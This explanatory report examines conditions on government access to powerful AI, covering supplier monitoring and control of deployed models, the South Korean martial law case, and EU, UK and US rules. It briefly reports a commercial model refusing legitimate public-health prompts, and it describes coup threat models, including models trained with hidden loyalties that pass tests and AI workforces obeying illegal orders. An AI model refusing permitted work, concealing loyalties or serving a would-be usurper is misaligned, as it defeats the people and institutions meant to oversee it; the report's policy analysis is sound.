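# Conditioning government access to powerful AI capabilities on oversight and safeguards

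## What does it mean to put conditions on a government's access to AI?

A condition on government access to AI is a requirement that a state body must meet before or while using a powerful AI model, with a stated consequence if it fails. State bodies include armies, police forces, intelligence services and ministries. The grantor is whoever can give, withhold or withdraw access, and may be a legislature, an executive office, a company or a foreign state. A parliament sets a condition when it lets the police search camera footage with AI only on a judge's warrant and takes the software away from forces that skip the warrant. A software company also sets one when its contract forbids a military customer to spy on civilians with its product and lets the company cut off a customer that does.

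Conditions on a government's access to AI concern how the state uses models on people, such as when an officer runs one to work out whom to watch, arrest or bomb. People often confuse these conditions with regulating AI companies or testing their models. A state regulates AI companies when it tells them how to build or sell their products, for instance by making them pay for harm that a model does. It tests models when its own experts examine a new one before release. Under a 2026 executive order, parts of the US government can have frontier models (the most capable ones of the day) up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Conditions on access differ from company regulation because they need somebody who can enforce rules against part of the state. Testing and use overlap in practice, because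 a security service that receives a model early to test it can also use it during those weeks.

### What a model does for a state body

A frontier model can write, translate, program and analyze documents on instruction. When connected to other software, it can also work as an agent, carrying out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses at the US Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense.

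AI agents can save a lot of time. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, said in November 2026 that an agent his team built in a tent at Fort Campbell had cut a cyber workflow of the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, which the team made for the White House's World Cup task force, shortened a reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Some of the work is much closer to the use of force. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described one example in June.

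Formal access to AI does not always let officials use it effectively. The Pentagon says its AI platform, GenAI.mil, drew 1.3 million users in its first five months (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*). But one US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not connect the model to an inbox or other programs (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

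Conditions on a government's access to AI can widen the gap between how fast it adopts the technology and how fast companies do. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that a government that is slow to adopt AI loses the ability to supervise companies that adopt it quickly, and may then rush to adopt it in a crisis, with little time for testing. Vaintrob adds that understaffed agencies simply drop safety measures that are too burdensome. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, has since raised the opposite concern that existing checks on armies, police and intelligence services are already weak, and that AI could weaken them further. Both concerns can be valid, so a condition that slows adoption needs to provide a protection that would otherwise be missing.

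### Weights and computing power

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which RAND, a US research organization, describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with the file and enough specialized chips can run the model.

Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, shows the two parts of access to AI, the model and the computing power to run it. In May 2025 a representative of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, arrived there under armed guard with the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases. The journalist Keating (2026) describes the delivery in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, and van der Weij quotes the passage in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The laboratory already had the computing power. It ran the model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia "superchips", which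 it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Venado was then the 19th-fastest machine in the world (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

### Three forms of access

What a supplier can see and stop depends mostly on where the weights are.

With hosted access, the model runs on computers that its supplier operates. Every request passes through them, so the supplier can log, screen or limit requests, or end the service. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted a day after the company agreed to supply the department's classified networks, describes such a deal in unusual detail for a public document. Under the agreement, OpenAI keeps its model in the cloud and runs a "safety stack" around it, which includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden. Engineers with security clearances help the users, and OpenAI can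 terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms. OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only deal excludes fully autonomous weapons, since those would need a model on the weapon itself. These were plans at the time of signing, and they would be hardest to carry out when a forbidden request looks like ordinary analysis.

A supplier may be able to monitor how a government uses its AI but not be allowed to. Forethought points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the supplier keeps no record of what its customer asked.

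When a model is installed on computers that a state body controls, the supplier cannot see how it is used. The best evidence comes from the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic won in a California district court, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the government won in a federal appeals court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the technical facts, which the government did not contest there. Once Anthropic delivers the model to the Department of War or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the prompts. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before operational use, without Anthropic's supervision.

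The same order describes what happens to a supplier's protections when its model is moved to a classified network. Commercial Claude has three: Anthropic trains the model toward human values and intentions, runs a monitor that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Training shapes the weights, so its effects remain after the move. The monitor in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, cannot intervene. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The usage policy barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it, and the court called it "a purely contractual limit".

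A supplier that has installed a model for a state body keeps one form of leverage, because it can refuse to deliver a replacement. A deployed Claude model cannot be patched like ordinary software and has to be replaced entirely with a new model. Without a replacement, the old model falls further behind its rivals each month. This leverage works slowly, and it does not limit what the state body does with the model it already has.

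A state that trains its own model has no outside supplier. It needs the data, engineers and chips, but it also holds the weights and all the records of their use. The US Army has gone part of the way. Its Cyber Command has built and trained a set of agents for roles such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and has let them operate first in a sealed-off test environment and then on the Army's part of the military network. In The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, explains that human operators check the agents' work and retrain them, and that the command wants to loosen the guardrails in steps. This may be careful, but the command itself writes the limits, judges whether the agents have met them, and decides when to relax them. The limits would be conditions in the full sense only if someone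 outside the command, such as a minister or the legislature that funds the program, had the power to refuse.

### The parts of a condition

Any of these forms of access can carry conditions. A complete condition has six parts: a grantor, requirements that must be met before access begins, requirements that must stay met while it lasts, evidence the grantor can use to check compliance, a consequence for a breach, and a way for access to end, including when nobody has broken a rule.

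A 2025 case illustrates all six. The grantor was Microsoft, which sold its Azure cloud service to a unit of the Israeli military. The requirement beforehand was slight, since the unit bought the service on standard terms. The requirement that had to stay true was in those terms, which Microsoft (2025) said in August prohibit using the service to store data from mass surveillance of civilians. *The Guardian* had just reported that the unit was storing recordings of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure. Microsoft made the statement in response and hired a law firm to investigate.

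Microsoft had limited evidence of how the Israeli defense ministry was using its services, because it had promised not to open customers' content and kept that promise. Its reviewers relied instead on the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported elements of *The Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He also thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get under its privacy commitments. Microsoft therefore learned of a likely breach of its terms from a newspaper, even though the servers were in its own buildings.

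Microsoft quickly disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It did not need the unit's cooperation to end this access. If the unit had been running a model installed on its own machines, the same decision would not have cut off access to the model.

Many arrangements lack one or more of the six parts. Claude Gov's usage policy had a grantor and clear prohibitions, but no evidence could reach the grantor. Google's contract for classified work gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, the Washington Examiner reported, so any limits on those decisions must come from the law or the department. Google was one of eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work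 with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026). The protection that phrase gives depends on what the law forbids and who checks compliance.

The government can also end access itself. On March 5, 2026, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On September 10, shortly after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He added that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

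Those other suppliers gave the department its outside option, the best capability it could use without the grantor's consent. The better the outside option, the less a grantor can ask for. A company with eight willing competitors can withhold its own product but do little more. A legislature has more power because a condition written into law binds the state body whichever supplier it uses. Even a law is harder to enforce for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because no supplier is in a position to notice a breach.

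### Civilian control, oversight and safeguards

Most proposals would make a government's access to AI conditional on some mixture of civilian control, oversight and safeguards. A state body can have one of these without the others, which is easy to overlook.

Civilian control means that armed and secret services take orders from elected and legally accountable civilians. It doesn't ensure that anyone outside the chain of command can check those orders. If an elected defense minister tells military intelligence to run a model over the phone records of opposition politicians, and the service obeys, civilian control has worked as designed. The abuse could still go undetected if no court, auditor or parliamentary committee can see records of how the model was used.

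Oversight is review of a state body by an institution that can obtain information from it and impose consequences. It can exist without civilian control. In a country where generals decide when troops move and take no orders from ministers, a national audit office may still have the right to inspect the army's software contracts and stop a payment. That would be a narrow form of oversight.

A safeguard is a rule or technical limit that protects people from misuse of a capability, and it can operate regardless of who is in command or who inspects. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. According to the district court, Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice or even negligence. The limit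 had blocked legitimate work. It would have blocked the same prompts from a junta's health ministry, and legislators in either country would have learned nothing from it.

The risk scores in Claude Gov fall somewhere between a safeguard and oversight. The monitor records them but cannot block a request, and the company that built it cannot read them. The scores would serve oversight if an inspector general or a congressional committee could demand them, understand them and act on them.

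## Why might AI weaken the checks that already exist?

A president's order has no effect until other people carry it out. Pilots have to fly the troops in, technicians have to open the databases, and prosecutors have to write the charges. Some of them refuse an unlawful order, and others obey it slowly or badly. If AI systems did those jobs, a ruler would need the consent of far fewer people, and this check, which no statute created, would disappear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power.

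The argument rests partly on historical evidence that rulers depend on cooperation and that people sometimes withhold it. The claims that AI could take over the jobs where refusal matters, and that governments would let it, are forecasts. South Korea provides a recent and well-documented test of the historical part, because its courts have spent much of the past two years working out who received which order and who acted on it.

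### The night of 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27, during a standoff with the opposition that controlled the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to keep lawmakers from voting. The Constitutional Court described his orders in its April 2025 ruling removing him from office, which Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025) gives in English. Yoon had the defense minister send soldiers to the Assembly. He told the Army Special Warfare Command and others to break down the doors and drag people out before enough lawmakers had gathered to vote. He called the national police chief six times, and the police blocked the entrances. The defense minister told the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Speaker and party leaders. Soldiers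 also went to the National Election Commission without a warrant, took the phones of the staff on duty and recorded its computer systems.

One formal check had already failed by then. Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before the president declares martial law. The court found that Yoon briefly told the prime minister and nine ministers his plan, gave them no chance to state their opinions, and went ahead without their countersignatures. Prosecutors later accused the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, of calling the meeting to make the decree look legitimate. WPXI's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 9 to 3 that prosecutors had not proved this accusation, and sent his case back to a lower court.

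Some officials then refused to help the operation, as Won (2025) describes in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters cross Seoul's airspace because the special forces would not clearly state their purpose, which delayed them by 40 minutes. All seven members of the counterintelligence command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps reported that the declaration was unconstitutional, and her corps sent no troops, though other corps did.

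Some soldiers dawdled. Counterintelligence soldiers sent to take the election servers stopped to eat instant noodles at a convenience store, according to a lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times (2024). Bizhankook reported that other teams from the same command had orders to make arrests but spent the night at highway rest stops and toll booths on the pretext of refueling or eating. At the Assembly, field commanders told the special forces chief, Kwak Jong-keun, "We cannot proceed," and he halted the entry, according to an early account in The Korea Times (2024).

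Many others obeyed. Some lawmakers had to climb walls to get past the police, and others never got in. Troops under the commander of the 707th Special Missions Group broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison for this, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026). While the counterintelligence soldiers lingered at the convenience store, agents from another command, Defense Intelligence, entered the election commission on the same order.

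At 01:02, about two and a half hours after the declaration, the lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court held that this was possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police". The Seoul Central District Court took a similar view when it sentenced five commanders in September 2026. It gave one of them, Lee Jin-woo, some credit for telling his troops to go unarmed, but attributed the lack of violence to reluctant field officers and soldiers and to citizens who resisted, according to Choi's *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (2026), a Korean report of the verdict. Two courts have therefore accepted that half-hearted obedience can protect a parliament, although it is impossible to know how much it would have achieved without the crowd outside.

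The criminal cases have made the line between refusing and obeying less clear. In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, to 12 years, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison*. Cho had sent officers to the Assembly but not carried out the order to arrest lawmakers. The table shows how several officials acted and what had happened to them by early December 2026. All the sentences in it are from courts of first instance.

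| Official | Conduct that night | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung, Defense Counterintelligence Command | Planned the arrest of 14 people and the seizure of election servers | 18 years | Choi |
| Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defense Command | Sent unarmed troops to the Assembly and passed on an order to drag lawmakers out | 15 years | Choi |
| Moon Sang-ho, Defense Intelligence Command | Sent agents to detain election staff and take data | 12 years | Choi |
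| Park An-su, martial law commander | Asked the police to close the Assembly, but forbade special forces to use Tasers and blank rounds | 10 years | Choi |
| Kwak Jong-keun, Army Special Warfare Command | Sent troops into the Assembly, then halted them | 9 years, after a reduction for helping investigators | Choi |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Closed the Assembly, but did not arrest lawmakers | 12 years | JURIST |

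Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case matters most here because he became the best-known refuser. He received a medal in 2025 for telling reinforcements not to cross Seogang Bridge to the Assembly. In August 2026 a second special counsel charged him with taking part in the insurrection, reversing the first one's decision. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *'내부고발' 홍장원, '회군 지시' 조성현 재판행* reports that investigators found Cho told an officer at about 01:04 that everyone inside had to come out, and first told him to wait at about 01:20. Both remarks came after the vote.

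Cho denies the charges. His lawyers argue that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counterterrorism drill and deliberately kept the troops passive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문* reported that when his trial opened in November, the presiding judge asked why he thought citizens were blocking the gates. The defense replied that it had been hard to tell at the time which orders were unlawful. Cho may also have slowed the operation earlier, since he had asked his commander to reconsider the order to remove lawmakers. But the instruction at the bridge came too late to save the vote, and the helicopters' 40-minute delay is better evidence for the argument.

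Hong Jang-won, then deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, is in a similar position. He revealed that Yoon had called him at about 22:53 and told him to "round them all up" and support the counterintelligence command. The second special counsel accuses him of building contacts with that command and of approving a briefing to the CIA that justified martial law, according to Herald Business' *Special prosecutor moves to indict ex-NIS deputy chief Hong Jang-won*. Hong denies it. On the day prosecutors indicted him, an appeals court found his testimony credible when it sentenced his former director.

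Yoon's life sentence is also under appeal, with a ruling due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Whatever the court rules, an elected president used the lawful chain of command against parliament, and some people in that chain were slow to carry out their orders.

### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

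Software could do some of the jobs that caused the delays in Seoul. A flight-clearance program would have processed the helicopters' request in seconds. It might well have refused, since Colonel Kim's reason for refusing was simple and a program can apply the same rule to a general as to a private pilot. But an administrator can change a program's permissions from a desk, whereas Yoon's side would have had to persuade, replace or overpower the colonel.

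Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a leader could gain that kind of control. The most direct is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey one person. They do not expect this by default, because public scrutiny should push governments to buy systems that follow the law, but they worry about ambiguity and haste. In one of their scenarios, officials facing a rival power buy robots to replace soldiers, and the makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots carry out some illegal orders. Today a human operator judges whether an instruction to a military AI system is legal. Without that operator, the system would have to make the judgment itself, and commanders may not want a weapon trained to refuse their orders.

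AI could also have hidden loyalties. A company executive, an official or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve that person when needed. The model could then help train its successors to do the same, until the army adopted one of them. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims. According to a 2025 assessment, however, such deception was crude and easy to find, and planting it in a prominent model would take so much technical work that someone would notice. Here too, the protection depends on many people being involved. If AI takes over AI research, as forecast, an executive could plant a loyalty without any engineer knowing.

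The remaining danger is exclusive access. Even if the army did not use AI at all, a few people could have much better models than everybody else and use them to plan, design weapons or break into other people's systems. The authors expect fewer companies to have the best models as training costs rise, and fewer people inside each company to have access as AI replaces the researchers who now need those models for their work. They also warn that heads of state and military leaders might demand unrestricted access on grounds of national security. Conditions that bind the ministries but exempt the leader's own office would widen the gap in access that the authors fear.

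These dangers can also combine. An official with exclusive access to a strong model could ask it how to get obedient AI systems into the army. Those systems would not need to replace the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

All of this is a forecast, as the paper acknowledges, and no known coup attempt has depended on AI. The paper's scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, planning and cyberattack, well beyond what existed in April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the first two dangers also require institutions to hand the work over to AI. Human operators still check what the US Army's cyber agents do, for example.

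### Watching and charging people with fewer staff

To put pressure on its opponents, a government needs to know where they are, what they say and what it could charge them with. Finding this out is mostly office work and does not require robot soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat this as a separate path to power. In their view, obedient AI in government offices could help with surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents long before AI replaces any soldier, and the effects could build up to a seizure of power from within.

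In Seoul, finding even the 14 people on the list required help from other agencies. Yeo asked the intelligence service to find them, and the police chief also received a list. According to Won, neither Hong nor the police chief cooperated. If one office holds the location data, it can find a phone with ordinary software and no AI. AI adds the ability to read and listen. The Israeli unit that stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers had a vast archive, which is of limited use until something can search it.

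An agency that wanted to spend an hour a day reading the messages of each of 80,000 people would need 10,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If AI cut the labor by 85 percent, as Captain Hetrick reported for his cyber workflow, the agency would need 1,500. His figure comes from a different kind of work and from the team that built the tool, so it gives only a sense of scale. But each analyst is also a possible witness to abuse, and a cut that large would remove most of those witnesses.

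Prosecution also requires people. Yeo's notes from before martial law provided for a joint investigation headquarters staffed by the military, prosecutors and police. According to Choi's *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담* (2026), the second special counsel alleges that the then prosecutor general, Shim Woo-jung, had his staff prepare a list of prosecutors to send there. Such a headquarters has to borrow lawyers from offices with their own chiefs and practices, and each request gives someone a chance to stall. An AI model that can search files for possible offenses and draft the legal papers reduces the number of requests, though a judge must still approve a warrant and officers must still make the arrest.

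This danger depends less on forecasts than the coup scenarios do, because government agencies already report large savings on similar tasks. It is uncertain whether a government would use those savings against its opponents, but Yoon's list shows that a democratic leader can want to.

### The case for faster adoption

Events in South Korea give reasons to doubt the argument so far, which treats human discretion as a protection. Police closed the parliament, and soldiers broke its windows. Weeks after the impeachment, Yoon used the presidential security service to resist arrest, and its loyal staff obstructed the courts. He is now serving a final seven-year sentence for that offense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Refusing can also be dangerous. One major who questioned the order to go to the election commission was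 allegedly beaten and forced onto the bus. An AI system built to follow the law would have no career to protect and no fear of a beating, so in principle it could be a more reliable check than a person.

AI can also leave better records than people do. The software around a model can store every instruction and answer, with the time and the user's name, whereas officials often give orders by phone and later forget them. Yoon's final conviction covers falsifying the martial law proclamation and later destroying it, and investigators had to rely on testimony, private notes and an intelligence officer's diary. A complete log would have settled much of the dispute over Colonel Cho's timing. But a log offers no protection unless someone keeps it where the leader cannot delete it, and a supplier under a zero-retention contract cannot do that. Logs also help only after the fact, so they could have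 helped convict Yoon but would not have delayed the troop helicopters.

The broadest objection is that a state can be too weak. Vaintrob worries that a US government that adopts AI slowly might lose the ability to supervise AI companies, fail to respond to crises that AI speeds up, and lose influence to private groups that adopt it first. At worst, it might become largely ineffective, and she recommends preparing private or foreign substitutes for its key functions in case that happens. Relying on those substitutes would move public power to bodies that voters do not control, so it would hardly improve civilian control.

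In *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "corridor" where state and society are both strong and hold each other in balance. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a language model classifies countries as the book does. In its results, China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave the corridor because the state dominates, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo stays near the bottom for the strength of both state and society. The model may well have learned the book's view of these countries, so the scores illustrate the theory better than they confirm it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Bullock, Hammond and Krier, applies the same concern to AI and treats both a state too weak to govern and one too strong to resist as dangers.

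Vaintrob does not recommend moving quickly everywhere. She warns that whoever controls a government's AI systems could steer them or lock in their behavior. She would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each measure, and she lists uses that would strengthen oversight, such as systems that find waste or corruption and report it to congressional committees.

Her figures also show that the Department of Defense accounts for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, although it has historically had a minority of federal spending on information technology. If the armed services adopt AI years before the auditors and legislators who review them, the checks weaken even if AI replaces no soldiers. Slowing every agency equally would leave that gap in place. The better response to both Forethought papers is to set strict conditions for an agency that wants to use a model to watch or arrest people,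 and much lighter ones for an audit office that wants to use a model to read that agency's files.

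## What do laws already require before a state body may use powerful AI?

Under the European Union's AI Act, which has applied in stages since 2025, an auditor who has a model summarize invoices faces almost no requirements, while a police officer who wants to scan a crowd for wanted faces usually needs a court's permission first. Britain's strictest rules apply to particular spying powers, whatever software the spies use. The United States relies mostly on instructions that the executive branch writes for itself.

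One case shows clearly how the three systems differ. Suppose a security service buys data on five million residents from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. The data include phone locations, shopping records and app use, and the service gets them without hacking a phone or ordering a company to hand over its records. It then has a model write a profile of each resident, covering where they sleep and worship, whom they meet, what they owe and how they probably vote.

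### The European Union

The AI Act's most detailed condition on police concerns live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Article 5 has banned police from using it in public places since February 2, 2025, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life; and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

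Even then, a police force needs a national law that permits the use. It must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, it must get authorization from a court, or from an independent authority whose decisions are binding, and limit the search to particular people, places and times. In an emergency, it may start at once but must apply for authorization within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the force must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. It must also report each use to the national data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

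Under this condition, an authority outside the police grants permission, the police must meet requirements before and during use, and failing to meet them has consequences. Punishment is the weakest part, because a company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities.

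Most other police AI that affects people's rights is classed as "high-risk", including systems that profile people during criminal investigations. Suppliers must test and document these systems and make them keep logs. Public bodies that use them must assess the effect on rights and assign trained people to supervise. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have since backed a new start date of December 2, 2027. On that timetable, police in December 2026 must follow the Act's bans but not yet its high-risk duties. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so a force that already has a profiling tool could use it for years before the duties apply.

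The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a state body or a contractor operates them. If the police use such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. When intelligence services use exempt systems, they are still limited by national law, national courts and the European Convention on Human Rights.

Those limits can be strong. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link and analyze their databases automatically. Hesse's police were already doing this with software from the US company Palantir. The court held that such analysis can intrude on people's rights beyond the original data collection, because it can produce new knowledge about them. It found that both laws set too low a threshold for using such analysis. The ruling concerned police,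 but its reasoning applies directly to the five million profiles, where the analysis does most of the harm.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 covers powers such as intercepting calls, hacking devices and holding large sets of personal data. The most intrusive of these powers require a warrant approved through a "double lock". An agency applies to a minister and explains why the warrant is necessary and proportionate. If the minister agrees, a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, reviews the decision by the standards a court would use in a legal challenge to the government. The warrant takes effect only if the commissioner approves it. In an emergency the minister can issue a warrant alone, but the commissioner must rule on it within three working days, and it is cancelled if the commissioner refuses approval.

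After approval, the commissioners' office examines the agencies' records and reports to the prime minister every year. People who believe that an agency has spied on them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving it, which hardly anybody could do.

Approval in advance depends heavily on honest applications, as one case shows. MI5, the domestic security service, stored intercepted material on systems where it could not ensure that staff deleted data on time. Some of its officials knew of the problem for years before MI5 told the commissioner in 2019. During that time ministers, and later judges, approved warrants assuming that the safeguards worked. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate inquiries. Neither the ministers nor the judges had caught the breach, which came to light only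 because MI5 eventually reported it.

The Act closely fits the purchased-data case because it regulates "bulk personal datasets", which are collections of personal data mostly about people who are of no interest to the intelligence services and are unlikely to become so. The services need a warrant to keep or examine one, even if they bought it. A warrant can cover a whole class of datasets unless the circumstances raise novel or contentious issues that a minister and a judge ought to consider separately. Profiling every resident with a new model would surely raise such issues.

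In 2024, Parliament loosened the regime for data in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. The head of a service can now authorize retention of this data without a minister, though a judicial commissioner must still approve the authorization or the category of data it falls under. The law lists factors for judging this expectation, including how far people have made the data public themselves. Years of location records should not qualify, but data scraped from public social media might, and a model can infer a great deal from such data.

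The regime for bulk datasets covers the intelligence services but not the police, who rely on general powers and on data protection and human rights law, even for live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

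### The United States

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on its use and M-25-22 on its purchase. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, privacy or safety. An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before deploying it. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, ensure a human can intervene and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

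The agency judges its own compliance, and no court or outside body has to approve the use. Its chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system by writing down the reasons, reporting the waiver to OMB and publishing a summary.

Both memoranda exclude national security systems, which include computer systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. A December 2025 OMB memorandum on "ideological biases" in AI excludes them too, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) noted in *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The strictest general rules therefore do not cover the agencies with the most intrusive powers.

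The Biden White House wrote separate rules for national security systems in October 2024, in National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It also required cost-benefit assessments, review by an independent authority, training and channels for whistleblowers. Toh (2025) pointed out in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that agencies had sweeping discretion to waive the framework's safeguards.

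President Trump rescinded the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum orders faster adoption of AI, but it also forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It calls for testing, but it names no independent body to review effects on people's rights and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Its clearest penalty is for suppliers, because agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including one that no company should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. The new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a new governance policy for national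 security systems.

#### Autonomous weapons

A similar rewrite affects Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before deployment. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The human judgment standard does not require a person to control each shot. Someone may assess the surroundings, launch the weapon and let it operate alone.

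NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon the same 90 days to update the directive. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had announced the move away from Anthropic's models, had told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited new threats, the lessons of the war with Iran and plans for missile interceptors that must act within 90 seconds, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter about the risks of a rapid update, especially one that shortened testing or limited human judgment.

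Congress requires the Pentagon to report these changes but has not given itself a veto over them. The Pentagon must brief Congress's defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. It must report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and, under the defense act for 2026, notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in these requirements, because the Pentagon need not send another notice when a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

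The same act requires a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but the framework isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments aren't due until January 2028. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a very powerful model that a dozen people use. The coup scenarios in the previous section depend on that kind of exclusive access.

#### How firmly executive rules hold

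An executive rule can fail in practice while it is still in force. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorized posts. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The director of the review explained that nobody had to comply because the tenets were a memo, not a department instruction.

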